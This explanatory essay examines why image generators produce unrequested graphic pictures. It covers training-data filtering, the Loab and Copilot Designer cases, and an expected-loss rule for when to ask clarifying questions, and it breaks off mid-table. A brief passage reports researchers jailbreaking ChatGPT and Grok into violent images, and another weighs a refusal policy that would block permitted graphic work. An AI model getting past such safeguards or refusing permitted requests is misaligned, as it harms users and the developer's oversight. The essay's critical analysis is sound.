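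OpenAI has published much less about its current models. It writes in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 that it uses safety classifiers to "prevent or reduce" harmful or sensitive content in the training data. Its only example is explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor. The passage doesn't mention violence or gore, how much OpenAI removed, or any comparison with an unfiltered model. "Harmful or sensitive content" could well include gore, so the omission isn't evidence that OpenAI kept it. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the training data contained many graphic pictures or few.

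### Loab

In September 2022, the artist Steph Maj Swanson, who posts as Supercomposite, described an older woman with a devastated expression and red, inflamed cheeks who had kept appearing in pictures from an image generator since April. Swanson called the figure Loab.

Swanson found Loab by using negative weighting, which tells the program to make a picture as unlike the prompt as possible. This corresponds to a negative value of w in the guidance formula. If the unconditional prediction for a pixel is 2 and the conditional prediction is 3, then w = −1 gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the program moves away from the prompt. Swanson first asked for the opposite of "Brando" and got a skyline logo with garbled lettering, then asked for the opposite of that logo and got Loab.

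Swanson then combined pictures of Loab with other pictures, including one of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, without any text. Some of the results were extremely gory. Loab kept coming back in later combinations, sometimes after she had seemed to vanish. Swanson attributed this to a statistical accident that had placed Loab close to gore in the model's internal map of pictures.

Parts of this have more ordinary explanations. In *Loab, an AI horror story*, Read attributes some of the creepiness to wishful pattern-matching, since many of the unsettling pictures in Swanson's thread don't look much like Loab. It also isn't surprising that if someone keeps giving a model a picture of a creepy-looking woman, some of her features keep appearing in the results.

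Geometry can explain why different starting points might lead to the same place. On a line from 0 to 10, the point farthest from 2, 3 or 4 is 10. Wherever you start on the line, the farthest point is one of the two ends. A model's internal space has many more dimensions, but it too may have relatively few "farthest points". Geometry doesn't explain why one of them would produce a picture of a sad woman with red cheeks.

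Read also suggests that the developer may have tuned the model to make attractive pictures. The opposite of a typical result would then tend to be unattractive, so a design choice that made ordinary pictures prettier would have made these worse. Such tuning would also fit the decorative defaults that researchers have found for ordinary vague requests.

None of this shows that the training data contained anyone like Loab, or that gory pictures in the data caused the disturbing images. Swanson never disclosed which generator produced them, so nobody can examine its data. In a CNET interview quoted by The Premier Daily, Swanson admitted having "embellished the creepiness" but stood by the description of the process, and said the exact technique no longer worked because the software had changed.

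Someone could have run a simple, fair test at the time by combining the angel tunnel image with fifty other portraits of unhappy people and counting the gory results. If the other faces had produced as much gore, Loab would have had no special connection to it.

### Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, spent about three months testing Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Jones complained in letters to Microsoft's board and the US Federal Trade Commission that ordinary requests produced sexual or violent pictures (Jones, 2024, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*). For "car accident", the system sometimes added a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. Jones gave the board an archive of more than 200 troubling examples.

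SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that CNBC successfully repeated the tests. According to IT Brew's *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech* (2024), the pictures CNBC confirmed for the term "pro-choice" included one of a demon about to eat an infant.

Jones told CNBC that the results gave an insight into "what the training dataset probably was" and how little anyone had cleaned it. This is possible, since OpenAI had loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures before training DALL-E 3, while adding narrower ones for the most explicit material. But the model could have produced the woman in front of the car without training on a photo of such a scene. Advertisements and calendars have long shown women in little clothing beside cars, and a model could easily combine one of those pictures with a crash. OpenAI would have had to train DALL-E 3 again with the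 stricter filters to separate these explanations, and it has published no such comparison.

There is better evidence about the safeguards. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT, which used the same model, would not give people the same harmful results, because the two companies had added different safeguards. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) also quotes him as calling DALL-E 3 the "core issue". Both statements can be true, because the safeguards and the model's training each contributed to what people saw. With ChatGPT's safeguards, fewer of these pictures would have reached Microsoft's users. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT also rewrote prompts, and Jones reported no rates for either product.

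Nothing suggests that anyone intended these pictures. OpenAI had foreseen the sexualized ones, and Jones quoted its 2023 system card to show that the company knew about the issue. But the quotation describes an early version of the model, and Jones's letters leave out the steps OpenAI took before launch. OpenAI gave no similar warning about violent pictures from harmless requests.

The case that Microsoft tolerated the problem is stronger. Jones had reported it internally and asked the company to withdraw the product. Jones then suggested that Microsoft at least add a warning and raise the age rating of the app, which it rated as suitable for everyone. Jones said that by March 2024 Microsoft had done none of these things. Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had recommended its internal reporting channels. Jones had already used those channels and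 described them as confusing and immature.

### Two systems with different styles

In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard had obtained violent pictures from both ChatGPT and Grok without explicitly requesting them. According to the article, Grok's pictures looked more stylized and ChatGPT's looked more realistic. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said the difference could stem from each company's training data.

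The difference could come from the training data, but the two systems differ in every factor in the first table except the request. A chat model may add a style to the prompt before the generator sees it, and later tuning can favor a certain look. The checks alone could also produce the difference. Suppose two companies' generators each make 100 realistic and 100 stylized violent pictures, and one company's check blocks 90 percent of the realistic ones but only half of the stylized ones. Its users would see 10 realistic pictures and 50 stylized ones, even if both companies had trained on identical data.

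An outsider could narrow this down by asking both systems for a few hundred harmless scenes, such as a kitchen or a bus stop, without naming a style. If Grok's pictures of these scenes were also more stylized, the difference would come from a general default and would not be evidence about violent pictures in the training data.

### Whether to remove graphic pictures from the training data

Developers can remove graphic pictures before training, or keep them and rely on checks. In the 2023 open letter to OpenAI's board, Jones argued for starting with the data because adding filters to a dangerous model is not enough. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2022 that a developer can always teach a model something new later, but making it forget something is much harder.

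The case for removal is strongest for open-weight models. People who download a model can switch off its checks, but they can't easily get it to produce what it never learned, although they can train it further on their own pictures. Removal also seems to do little harm to image quality. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss when they filtered their data, either on everyday scenes or on the prompts meant to provoke unsafe content. But each score covered thousands of pictures, so a decline in one subject, such as surgery, might not have shown up.

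That risk is one of the main reasons to keep some graphic pictures in the training data. OpenAI's rules allow gore in medical and historical contexts, and a model trained without pictures of open chests may draw one badly. A check on finished pictures can, in principle, let an accurate one through. The check has to be trained on graphic pictures, but it can be a separate model, so this is no reason to train the generator on them.

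Filtering also has drawbacks, which depend on how carefully the developer does it. OpenAI's filtering removed harmless pictures and required extra weighting. Later tuning can also reduce the benefits. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, tuning on a few thousand safe pictures raised the cleaned model's rate of unsafe pictures by more than filtering had lowered it, though the cleaned model stayed slightly safer than the others after the same tuning.

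None of this applies to images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess and which developers have to remove. For gore, a company that runs its own service has reason to filter out the most extreme pictures, keep medical and historical ones, and check every result. A developer that releases its weights can't count on those checks and should filter more strictly.

For unrequested pictures, the evidence favors checks, since removing unsafe training pictures had no measurable effect on ordinary prompts, though those prompts all described something. Friedrich and colleagues have released their models to researchers, who could give the cleaned and uncleaned versions an empty prompt, or just the words "a restored photograph", a few thousand times each. If the uncleaned versions drew more injured people, this would be the first direct evidence that graphic training pictures contribute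 to results like those of June 2026.

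## When to ask the user and when to guess

An image generator can find out what the user wants by asking a clarifying question. Removing graphic pictures from the training data and checking finished pictures can both make disturbing results rarer, but they don't provide that information. Answering questions takes the user time and effort, so the system shouldn't ask about everything that a request leaves open.

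### The basic rule

A system should ask when the expected loss that the answer would prevent is greater than the cost of the question. Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading of the request is right, L the cost of a wrong picture, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. The system should then ask if

(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose a wrong picture costs 10 and a question costs 2, in some unit of the user's time and annoyance.

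| Probability that the likeliest reading is right | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | Guess |

Uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask. If a user requests "a dog", the system may have only a 10 percent chance of picking the breed the user would have named. But if the penalty for a wrong breed is 1, the expected penalty for guessing is 0.9, which is still lower than the penalty for asking a question. With a missing family photo, the chance of guessing right is practically zero, so the expected penalty is the full 10 for a wrong guess.

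The user's answer may also leave the system unsure. If it only raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6, which is worse than the 5 from guessing at once. If it raises p to 0.9, the expected loss from asking is 3. A second question would then add 2 to the loss and remove at most 1, so the system should stop asking and draw.

People seem to follow a similar rule. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models the choice by expected regret, meaning how much someone stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In two experiments, one where people responded to questions in words and one where they chose between asking and acting, they tended to ask in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss. The model also predicts that uncertainty matters most when mistakes do the most harm, which follows from the rule because it multiplies the chance of a mistake by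 the harm. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected loss from guessing rises by 4 if the loss from a wrong picture is 10, but by only 0.4 if it is 1.

All this depends on a reasonable estimate of p. A model that produces a mirage may be too confident to ask about the missing picture, so the system should count the attachments rather than rely on the model's confidence.

### When one possible picture would be distressing

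A small chance of a very bad result can outweigh a high chance of a good one. Take the case where the likeliest reading is right 90 percent of the time, and suppose that in 1 percent of cases the guess would give the user a picture that upsets them badly, at a cost of 300. Guessing now costs

0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 300 = 3.9,

and asking wins, even though the system is as sure of the user's meaning as before. With these numbers, asking becomes the better choice once the distressing picture costs more than 110.

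The system can also choose the guess with the lowest expected loss instead of the most likely reading. Suppose 60 percent of the people who ask for a horror poster want visible blood. A bloody poster has a loss of 50 if the user didn't want blood, and a bloodless poster has a loss of 5 if the user did. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 50 = 20 for the bloody poster and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for the bloodless one. The bloodless poster is a much better guess even though most of these users want blood, and it is almost as good as asking a question if asking has a loss of 2.

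A question only reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. It can't prevent an injury that the generator adds to a harmless scene.

### Showing several drafts

A system that can show several pictures at once can draw one for each likely reading of a request. Suppose the three most likely readings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. Suppose also that the penalty is 10 if no picture is right, 2 for asking a question and 1 for making the user look through three pictures. Drawing all three leaves a 5 percent chance that none is right, which adds an expected penalty of 0.5. The total is 1.5, compared with 2 for a question and 5 for a single guess.

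The drafts have to differ in the feature that matters. Three drafts that all show the model's default would cost 6, because the user would have more to look at and no better chance of finding the right one.

Offering several drafts is a poor choice when one of them might be distressing, because the user sees them all and a good draft doesn't undo the shock of a bad one. If each draft has a 1 percent chance of upsetting the user, the chance that at least one of three independent drafts will do so is about 3 percent.

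The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) recommends something similar for short texts. When a user wants a post about a Mother's Day discount on baked goods, the preferred reply offers three versions with different tones and then asks whether to include anything about the brand. The user can choose a version, answer the question or do both.

### When nobody is there to answer

Many requests come from programs, such as one that illustrates a thousand product pages overnight. A question would stop the job, or the program might treat the question as the result. If no picture is as bad as a wrong one, any guess with some chance of being right is better than asking.

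When a wrong picture would be worse than none, the program should return an error instead of guessing, unless a person will check the picture before printing. For example, a mistake printed on thousands of leaflets might count as a loss of 50. A guess with a 0.5 probability of being wrong would then have an expected loss of 25, compared with a loss of 10 for returning an error.

OpenAI encourages clarifying questions only in interactive settings. In automated use, its models should return exactly what the developer requested, in the requested format, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. In one example, the request is for JavaScript code and nothing else. The model should pick an environment and mention it in a comment instead of asking where the code will run. For pictures, the model's assumptions can go in the revised prompt.

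Developers can also let the model ask questions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a coding app accepts only structured output, but one permitted output is a clarifying question, which the app passes on to its user.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the defaults in the first Model Spec, published in May 2024. Under the October 2025 version, models should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, which is the rule above without numbers. They should first look for the answer in the context, and they can state a trivial assumption for the user to correct instead of asking. Unless a mistake would be too harmful or the task is too ambiguous, a model should usually "take a stab" at the task and mention what information would help.

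The examples show where OpenAI draws the line.

| Request | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| A Valentine's Day card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, unless the model already knows which one the user follows |
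| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Explain that the label is unreadable and ask for the name |

The Valentine's card looks like an exception to the practice of guessing when a bad first draft would do little harm. OpenAI's reason for asking first is that a completely generic card wouldn't advance the conversation. Under the rule, p is close to zero because a card with nothing personal in it is almost certainly not what the user wants. The same reasoning applies to some pictures, such as a generic couple on an anniversary card, though a generic dog is often fine.

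The pill bottle case is the closest of these to a missing photo. OpenAI counts it as a violation to guess that the pill is ibuprofen or to reply only "I can't answer that." The guess could hurt someone, and the bare refusal leaves out how the user could fix the problem.

Text models can sometimes avoid both asking and guessing. If a user wants to know what to ask a nurse before a procedure, OpenAI's model should write "your nurse" rather than "her". An image generator that draws the nurse usually has to choose a gender.

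Microsoft's *Pattern 10A* similarly advises product designers to set a level of uncertainty at which the system asks the user, and to consider not interrupting when confidence is high. The pattern is for systems that can estimate their own uncertainty and list the likely alternatives. That is easy when the user has two contacts called Bill, Microsoft's example of a case where asking is less trouble than calling the wrong person. When a family photo is missing, the system has no short list of families to choose from, so it should ask for the file.

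Systems that carry out long tasks on their own have to guess more often. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, expects such systems to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. A picture in a private chat has few side effects, but one that the system also posts to a company's website has more, and other people may see it before the user does.

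### Early agents that asked about pictures

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes three prototypes, built at Google DeepMind, that ask the user questions before they draw. Each turns the request into a "belief graph", a list of the things that might appear in the picture, with their features and relations. If the request is for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 35 percent chance of a fork and a 9 percent chance that the food is American.

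Each item also has an importance score. The first prototype multiplies this score by the item's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and asks about the item with the highest product. For example, four equally likely cuisines have an entropy of 2 bits, and eight equally likely kinds of wood have an entropy of 3 bits. If cuisine has an importance of 0.9 and wood 0.2, the products are 1.8 and 0.6, so the agent asks about the cuisine even though the wood is more uncertain.

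The second prototype gives the graph to a language model, which writes the question. The third bases its questions on the conversation so far rather than the graph, and follows a few principles: don't repeat a question, reduce uncertainty, stay relevant and make the question easy to answer.

To test the prototypes, Hahn and colleagues started with a target picture and a detailed description of it. A language model played the user, making a short request and then using the description to answer 15 questions. The table shows how well the final picture matched the description, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three collections of pictures.

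| System | Everyday photos (COCO) | Pictures with dense captions (ImageInWords) | Design scenes (DesignBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Highest-scoring item | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Language model with the graph | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Language model with principles | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

The third prototype, which ignored the graph when choosing questions, did best. The second relied too much on the importance scores, and its questions got worse when those scores were wrong. The third also had an advantage because it asked open-ended questions, which brought in more information but were harder to answer.

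The human ratings favor the agents less strongly than the headline figure suggests. Hahn and colleagues report that raters preferred the agents' pictures in more than 80 percent of cases. But they ranked pictures from three agents and one system that asked no questions, so random choice would have favored an agent 75 percent of the time. The picture made without questions came closest to the target's content in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the collection, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The agents did better on style.

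The simulated user also never got tired of answering. On one collection, the match between the picture and the description stopped improving after about ten questions, and few real users would answer that many for one picture. In a separate survey of 143 people who used image generators at least once a month, 60 percent thought clarifying questions were likely or very likely to help them, and another 32 percent thought they could, though they were rating a proposed feature. But 55 percent were often frustrated by how many times they had to revise a prompt, so a wrong first picture can frustrate users too.

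### Training a model to ask better questions

The prototypes followed instructions about what to ask. In October 2026, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to find out for itself which questions are useful. They define the value of a question as

value = expected result of the best choice after hearing the answer − expected result of the best choice now.

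In the first worked example, a right picture scores 0 and a wrong one −10, and the best guess has an expected score of −5. A question that establishes which picture is right raises the expected score to 0, so it is worth 5 points before subtracting the penalty for asking.

The training needed no conversations with real people:

1. A language model splits a very detailed description of a photo into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?"
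2. The program hides between 1 and 15 of the details, and another model writes a natural request from the rest.
3. The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, asks questions. A simulated user with the full description answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a final description, and a judge model counts how many hidden details it contains. The share recovered is the reward.

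The assistant goes through each request 32 times per round of training, and the program compares each conversation with the average for that request. If the average conversation recovers 40 percent of the hidden details, the assistant becomes more likely to ask the questions from a conversation that recovers 60 percent and less likely to ask those from one that recovers 20 percent. Most of the conversations recover the details that the assistant could have guessed from the request, so those details have little effect on the comparison.

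Training made the model better at asking about hidden details but not at guessing them. On 78 new requests, with one question allowed per hidden detail, the original model recovered 27.7 percent of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2 percent. Without questions, the original model recovered 14.8 percent and the trained model 13.6 percent.

Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version on impatient users, who might stop answering at any point. They expected it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But when tested with impatient users, this version recovered 65.9 percent of the details, slightly less than the 69.1 percent for the version trained on patient users.

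When the trained models could decide when to stop, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This is not surprising, because the training fixed the number of questions in advance and never penalized the assistant for asking one. It taught the model which question to ask, but not how to weigh a question's value against the burden of asking it, which the rule also requires.

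### How real users responded

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the original model and the version trained on patient users with 76 people, who made 456 pictures in all. Each participant looked at a target photo, wrote a prompt for it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The system drew one picture at the end. These are the averages per picture:

| | Original model | Trained model |
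|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Gain in similarity to the target photo | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gain compares the final picture with one made from the participant's first prompt, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. It is small for both models but nearly twice as large for the trained one. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, although they read and wrote more. The number of questions is therefore an incomplete measure of c, since one long question can take more effort than two short ones.

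The study's setup favored asking questions. Participants could check the target photo whenever the assistant asked about it, whereas someone who just wants a picture of a dog may have no breed in mind. Participants' first prompts were also unusually thorough, with a median of 74 words. The study is good evidence that training improves the questions an assistant asks people who know exactly what they want, but it doesn't show how often an assistant should question someone who enters a two-word prompt.

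*CLARA* (2026), a smaller study with looser tasks, had six people ask three systems to tidy a desk, organize a floor and arrange a kitchen in pictures. They rated Gemini 2.0, which asked no questions, notably lower than the CLARA system, which asked how they wanted the objects arranged. When the researchers gave Gemini the instructions that CLARA had gathered, the results were sometimes still unsatisfactory, so a user's answers are useful only if the generator can act on them. Six people are too few to tell how much asking helps.

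*SketchDynamics* (2026) tested a system that turns rough sketches into animations and asks about unclear parts. One participant wanted help only after drawing "something unusual", which is when a guess is most likely to be wrong. The system stores the user's answers so that it doesn't ask the same question again in later requests.

### The instruction "no questions"

Users who tell the system not to ask anything are reporting a higher c. If c is 6 instead of 2, a guess that is right half the time has an expected loss of 5 and becomes the better choice. OpenAI's advice on clarifying questions has the lowest rank in the Model Spec, so users can override it.

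A user who forbids questions lets the system choose any details the request left open, such as breed, style or background, and accepts that they may have to try again. This is reasonable because they can foresee these consequences and will be the one affected by them.

A user's instruction not to ask questions can't accept harm on behalf of someone else, such as a neighbor whose face appears in the picture, and it can't override OpenAI's rule on extreme gore. It is also weak evidence that the user consents to anything they had no reason to expect. For example, a person who wants an old family photo restored without any questions hasn't agreed to look at a mutilated body.

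An image generator that has been told not to ask questions can still report a missing file, because a report isn't a question. "No photo arrived, so I haven't restored anything" gives the user a fact they probably didn't know and leaves them nothing to decide. OpenAI tells its models to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and gives this rule the highest rank. Someone who forbids questions usually wants to save time, and an invented photo would waste more of it than a one-line notice.

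A user can reasonably forbid the model to ask for another upload, as the request that Kashtanova posted in June did. The case against telling the user that the photo is missing is less convincing. As with a question, the user still has to do something before getting a picture, but forbidding the question doesn't supply the photo. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user holds a document up to the camera and glare hides the text. The preferred reply mentions the glare and asks the user to adjust the page. If the user had banned questions, the model could still mention the glare without asking for anything.

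If the user knows there is no photo and wants the system to make one up, nothing is missing, and the system can treat the request like any other vague one and draw something. An instruction not to ask questions isn't enough to show that the user wants this, because someone who forgot to attach a photo might include the same instruction.

In automated use, a format instruction can rule out even a useful warning. If a developer wants only the edited code back, OpenAI's model should leave a possible bug in place without comment, although in a chat it should point the bug out. But the developer still gets the edited code, whereas an image service that invents a photo because the original is missing hasn't restored anything. The service can return an error for the missing file, as ordinary software does, without breaking its format.

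## What a reasonable model should do

A system that reports a missing photo has dealt with only one kind of request. In other cases nothing is missing, but the user wants to see blood, or may be a child. People disagree about what the model should do, and most of the disagreement is between four positions:

- **The tool view.** The model should draw whatever the words most suggest.
- **The colleague view.** The model should act like a careful colleague and say what is missing.
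- **The harmless-picture view.** When in doubt, the model should draw something mild.
- **The refusal view.** The model should decline when the likely result is graphic.

### The case for each position

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) supports the tool view when it describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". People can learn to use a tool that follows their words. If the prompt "an old ship" produces a ship in a storm, they can add "calm sea" and try again, without having to guess what the company thinks they ought to want. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists a guideline that no topic is off limits unless a stricter rule excludes it. One person discussing the June pictures online compared image generators to libraries, which also have gory books.

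But "what the words most suggest" can mean either what an ordinary reader would take the user to want or what the model's training associates with the words. For "a dog", the two are much the same. They differ when a user asks the model to restore a photo that never arrived. A reader understands that the user has a particular photo in mind, but the model's associations produce a picture of strangers.

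The colleague view starts from what a person would do. A photo restorer who received an email without its attachment would send a one-sentence reply saying so, because the customer doesn't know it's missing. In its first Model Spec, OpenAI asked for as much help as possible "without overstepping", and inventing somebody's family photo clearly oversteps. The weakness of this view is that the model has to detect that the picture is missing, and models that produce mirages often don't.

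On the harmless-picture view, an image generator that can't tell what the user wants should produce a landscape rather than a corpse, since it always produces something. Engineers apply the same idea when they design railway signals to show red if the power fails. This approach works even when nobody is there to answer a question. But a harmless picture can still be wrong, and a pleasant portrait of a stranger is easier to mistake for a real restoration than a picture of a man with a fish's head. If a program restores 500 photos overnight and three of the files are missing, it could add portraits of three strangers to a family album.

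Refusing requests that are likely to produce graphic pictures keeps those pictures from upsetting anyone. It also stops some forbidden pictures that checks on finished pictures would miss, and it is more honest than silently drawing something milder. But the rules allow many graphic pictures, and a model that refuses whatever is likely to be graphic will refuse many of them.

The tool and colleague views are mainly about what the user wants, while the other two are mainly about what could go wrong. A developer can combine them, but then has to decide which takes priority.

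### The "working as designed" argument

Some people who discussed the June pictures thought that the model had done nothing wrong. Their argument, a version of the tool view, goes roughly like this:

1. The request hinted that the missing photo was graphic.
2. A person who read the request would imagine a graphic photo.
3. A model should draw what a person would imagine.
4. So a graphic picture was an apt response.

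The third premise is reasonable for many requests. If a user asks what might be waiting behind the door in a ghost story, the model is right to draw what a reader would imagine.

Others replied that the first version of the request contained no hints and that people added them later. Press accounts at least partly support this. According to Android Authority, Kashtanova found that asking for a restoration with nothing attached was enough, and people who tried the same request got "weird, often scary images". If the first version contained no hint, the first premise is false and the argument fails for that version. It could still justify the pictures people got from later versions.

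Even for those versions, the second premise is only loosely true. A "graphic" photo could show surgery, a naked person or a battlefield. Readers would agree that it was probably unpleasant but would imagine different pictures.

The third premise is the weakest, because the user asked for one particular photo. Suppose 70 percent of the photos people describe this way show an injury. An injury is then the best guess, but the generator has almost no chance of drawing the right person with the right injury. Similarly, a laboratory that lost a blood sample could report the most common result and often be correct without having tested the patient's blood.

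Saying that a system works "as designed" is also a claim about its developer, and OpenAI has published a standard for checking that claim, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The 2025 version ruled out extreme gore without a suitable context. An extremely gory picture without that context may be a natural result of how the system works, but OpenAI didn't design the system to produce it.

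### Imagining a picture and delivering one

Another reply to the argument is that imagining a picture is different from delivering it. The photo restorer might well picture something horrible when reading the customer's email, but wouldn't paint it and send it back.

*The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion* (Wicken, Keogh and Pearson, 2021) compared people who can't form mental images, a condition called aphantasia, with people who can. The participants read frightening stories and imagined the scenes while the researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when someone is emotionally aroused. It rose in the general population but stayed flat in people with aphantasia. When the participants looked at frightening pictures instead, the difference disappeared. The effect of a written description therefore depends partly on the reader's imagination, while a picture can frighten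 even someone who would never have imagined the scene.

But most people do form mental images, and these can be upsetting too. According to the review *Emotional Mental Imagery as Simulation of Reality*, people's hearts sped up when they pictured what frightening sentences they had memorized described, but not when they silently repeated the words.

People may imagine what a picture leaves out. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, had 309 people act as content moderators and judge 32 pictures, most of them disturbing. They randomly assigned participants to see the pictures unaltered, in gray or blurred. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. Those who saw blurred pictures reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the details, averaging 3.76 on a scale from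 1 to 4. This might explain why blurring didn't help, but the study wasn't designed to establish the cause.

So the reply should depend on who has to see the picture, which is a stronger basis than the claim that imagination is harmless. The restorer can imagine something horrible without affecting the customer, but if a model draws it, the customer sees it. The "working as designed" argument equates the model with the person imagining and leaves out the person who receives the result.

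Users who describe graphic content in their own photo have normally already seen it, and they may have mentioned it only out of politeness. They have agreed to look at that photo again, not at a new one. This weakens the argument defenders can make that a user who hints at graphic content has agreed to see some.

### How much harm an unexpected picture does

The best evidence on graphic pictures comes from research on news coverage, which Holman, Garfin and Silver review in *It matters what you see* (2024). The review includes their own survey of 4,675 people after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. Following six or more hours of coverage a day in the week afterwards predicted acute stress more strongly than having been at the bombings. In a later analysis, people who had more often seen bloody pictures reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress six months on, even after the researchers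 adjusted for the total amount of coverage.

These findings are correlations. People who are already distressed may look at more pictures, although the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health problems where they had the data. People in the studies also saw pictures of a real attack again and again, which differs from seeing a single generated picture in a chat window.

Other studies suggest that repetition matters a great deal. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, moderators who saw distressing material every day reported more psychological distress than the rest. Those who saw it weekly or monthly reported about as much distress as those who saw it less often.

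Knowing a picture is fake may also help. Holman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated bloody pictures less negatively if the researchers told them the pictures were not real. The effect was clearest in men, while women rated both kinds equally negatively. Someone who asks for a drawing knows the result is invented, but someone who asks for a restoration expects a real person and may need a moment to realize that the injured stranger on the screen doesn't exist.

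Generated pictures can provoke an emotional reaction. Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, showed 109 people established test pictures and AI-made counterparts without telling them where any of the pictures came from. The unpleasant ones included injuries and mutilation. Ratings of how pleasant the pictures were correlated strongly between the two sets (0.88). Brain responses to emotional pictures followed the same pattern in both sets, though the effects were generally weaker for the AI-made ones. The researchers used old versions of Stable Diffusion and Stable Cascade, so more realistic generators might narrow the gap.

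The participants in that study knew that some pictures could be disturbing, so the study can't show how surprise affects distress. Holman and colleagues suggest that surprise may increase it. In interviews for *Difficulties Encountered by People With Depression and Anxiety on the Web*, 17 of 21 people with depression or anxiety described being upset by unexpected, irrelevant and inappropriate content, as did 6 of 7 people in a comparison group.

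Nicklin, Swain and Lloyd (2020), in *Reactions to Unsolicited Violent, and Sexual, Explicit Media Content*, asked 225 social media users about unsolicited violent material from friends. People who had received more of it found it funnier and more exciting, but not significantly less disturbing. The sample was mostly women and more than half students, and participants who had never received such material had to guess how they would react.

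An unexpected graphic picture probably upsets most people, at least briefly. The evidence of lasting harm mostly concerns heavy exposure to real events, so one generated picture is unlikely to do lasting damage to most users. The risk is probably greater for people who have lived through violence, and the system usually can't identify them.

### What tighter limits would cost everyone else

A developer could respond to the June pictures by making all its filters stricter, but OpenAI had been moving in the other direction. Jang explains in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company wanted fewer outright refusals on sensitive subjects and narrower rules aimed at real-world harm.

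Filters already stop some harmless pictures. A user of OpenAI's forum reported in *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)* that the service had made a low-quality picture of a woman eating a slice of pizza but blocked the same request at higher quality as "sexual". Some people discussing the June pictures also feared that safety limits would leave ordinary users with weak models while governments and large companies kept the strong ones.

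At OpenAI's scale, a stricter filter that wrongly blocked one more picture in 10,000 would stop about 400,000 harmless pictures a week. If an unrequested graphic picture is 100 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one, the filter would have to prevent more than 4,000 unrequested graphic pictures a week to be worthwhile, and nobody outside the company knows whether there are that many.

A developer can avoid most of this downside with narrower measures. A check for missing or blank files, for example, affects only requests with that problem.

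The developer could also make the check on finished pictures stricter when nothing in the request called for anything graphic. This wouldn't affect requests for graphic content, such as a teacher's request for wounded soldiers, but the system would withhold a wedding photo that came out with an open wound in it. The stricter check would still block some acceptable pictures, such as a spooky house wrongly flagged as graphic.

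### Whether a warning would be enough

A system could also show the graphic picture with a warning so that it doesn't take users by surprise, but the evidence for warnings is poor. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the available experiments and found that warnings didn't change how people felt about negative material, though they did make people more uneasy beforehand. Warnings also didn't reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances they made people more likely to look.

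Blurring has similar problems. In a second experiment by Lewitzka and colleagues, 365 people chose how to view the pictures. Those who picked gray or blurred versions believed the changes had helped, but their mood and anxiety worsened about as much as everyone else's. They also found their unwanted memories of the pictures more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people chose the altered versions.

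These participants all had to examine every picture, but a user can leave a picture blurred. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, people described blurs and warnings as giving them a choice about whether to look, and one said they scrolled past. That choice is worth offering when the user might want the hidden picture. Users don't want an invented replacement for a missing photo, so it is better for the system to show nothing and explain why.

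### Six cases

The table shows what each position recommends if a developer applies it literally and on its own.

| Request | Tool | Colleague | Harmless picture | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Draw anything" | Draw the default | Draw, and offer to change it | Draw something mild | Draw |
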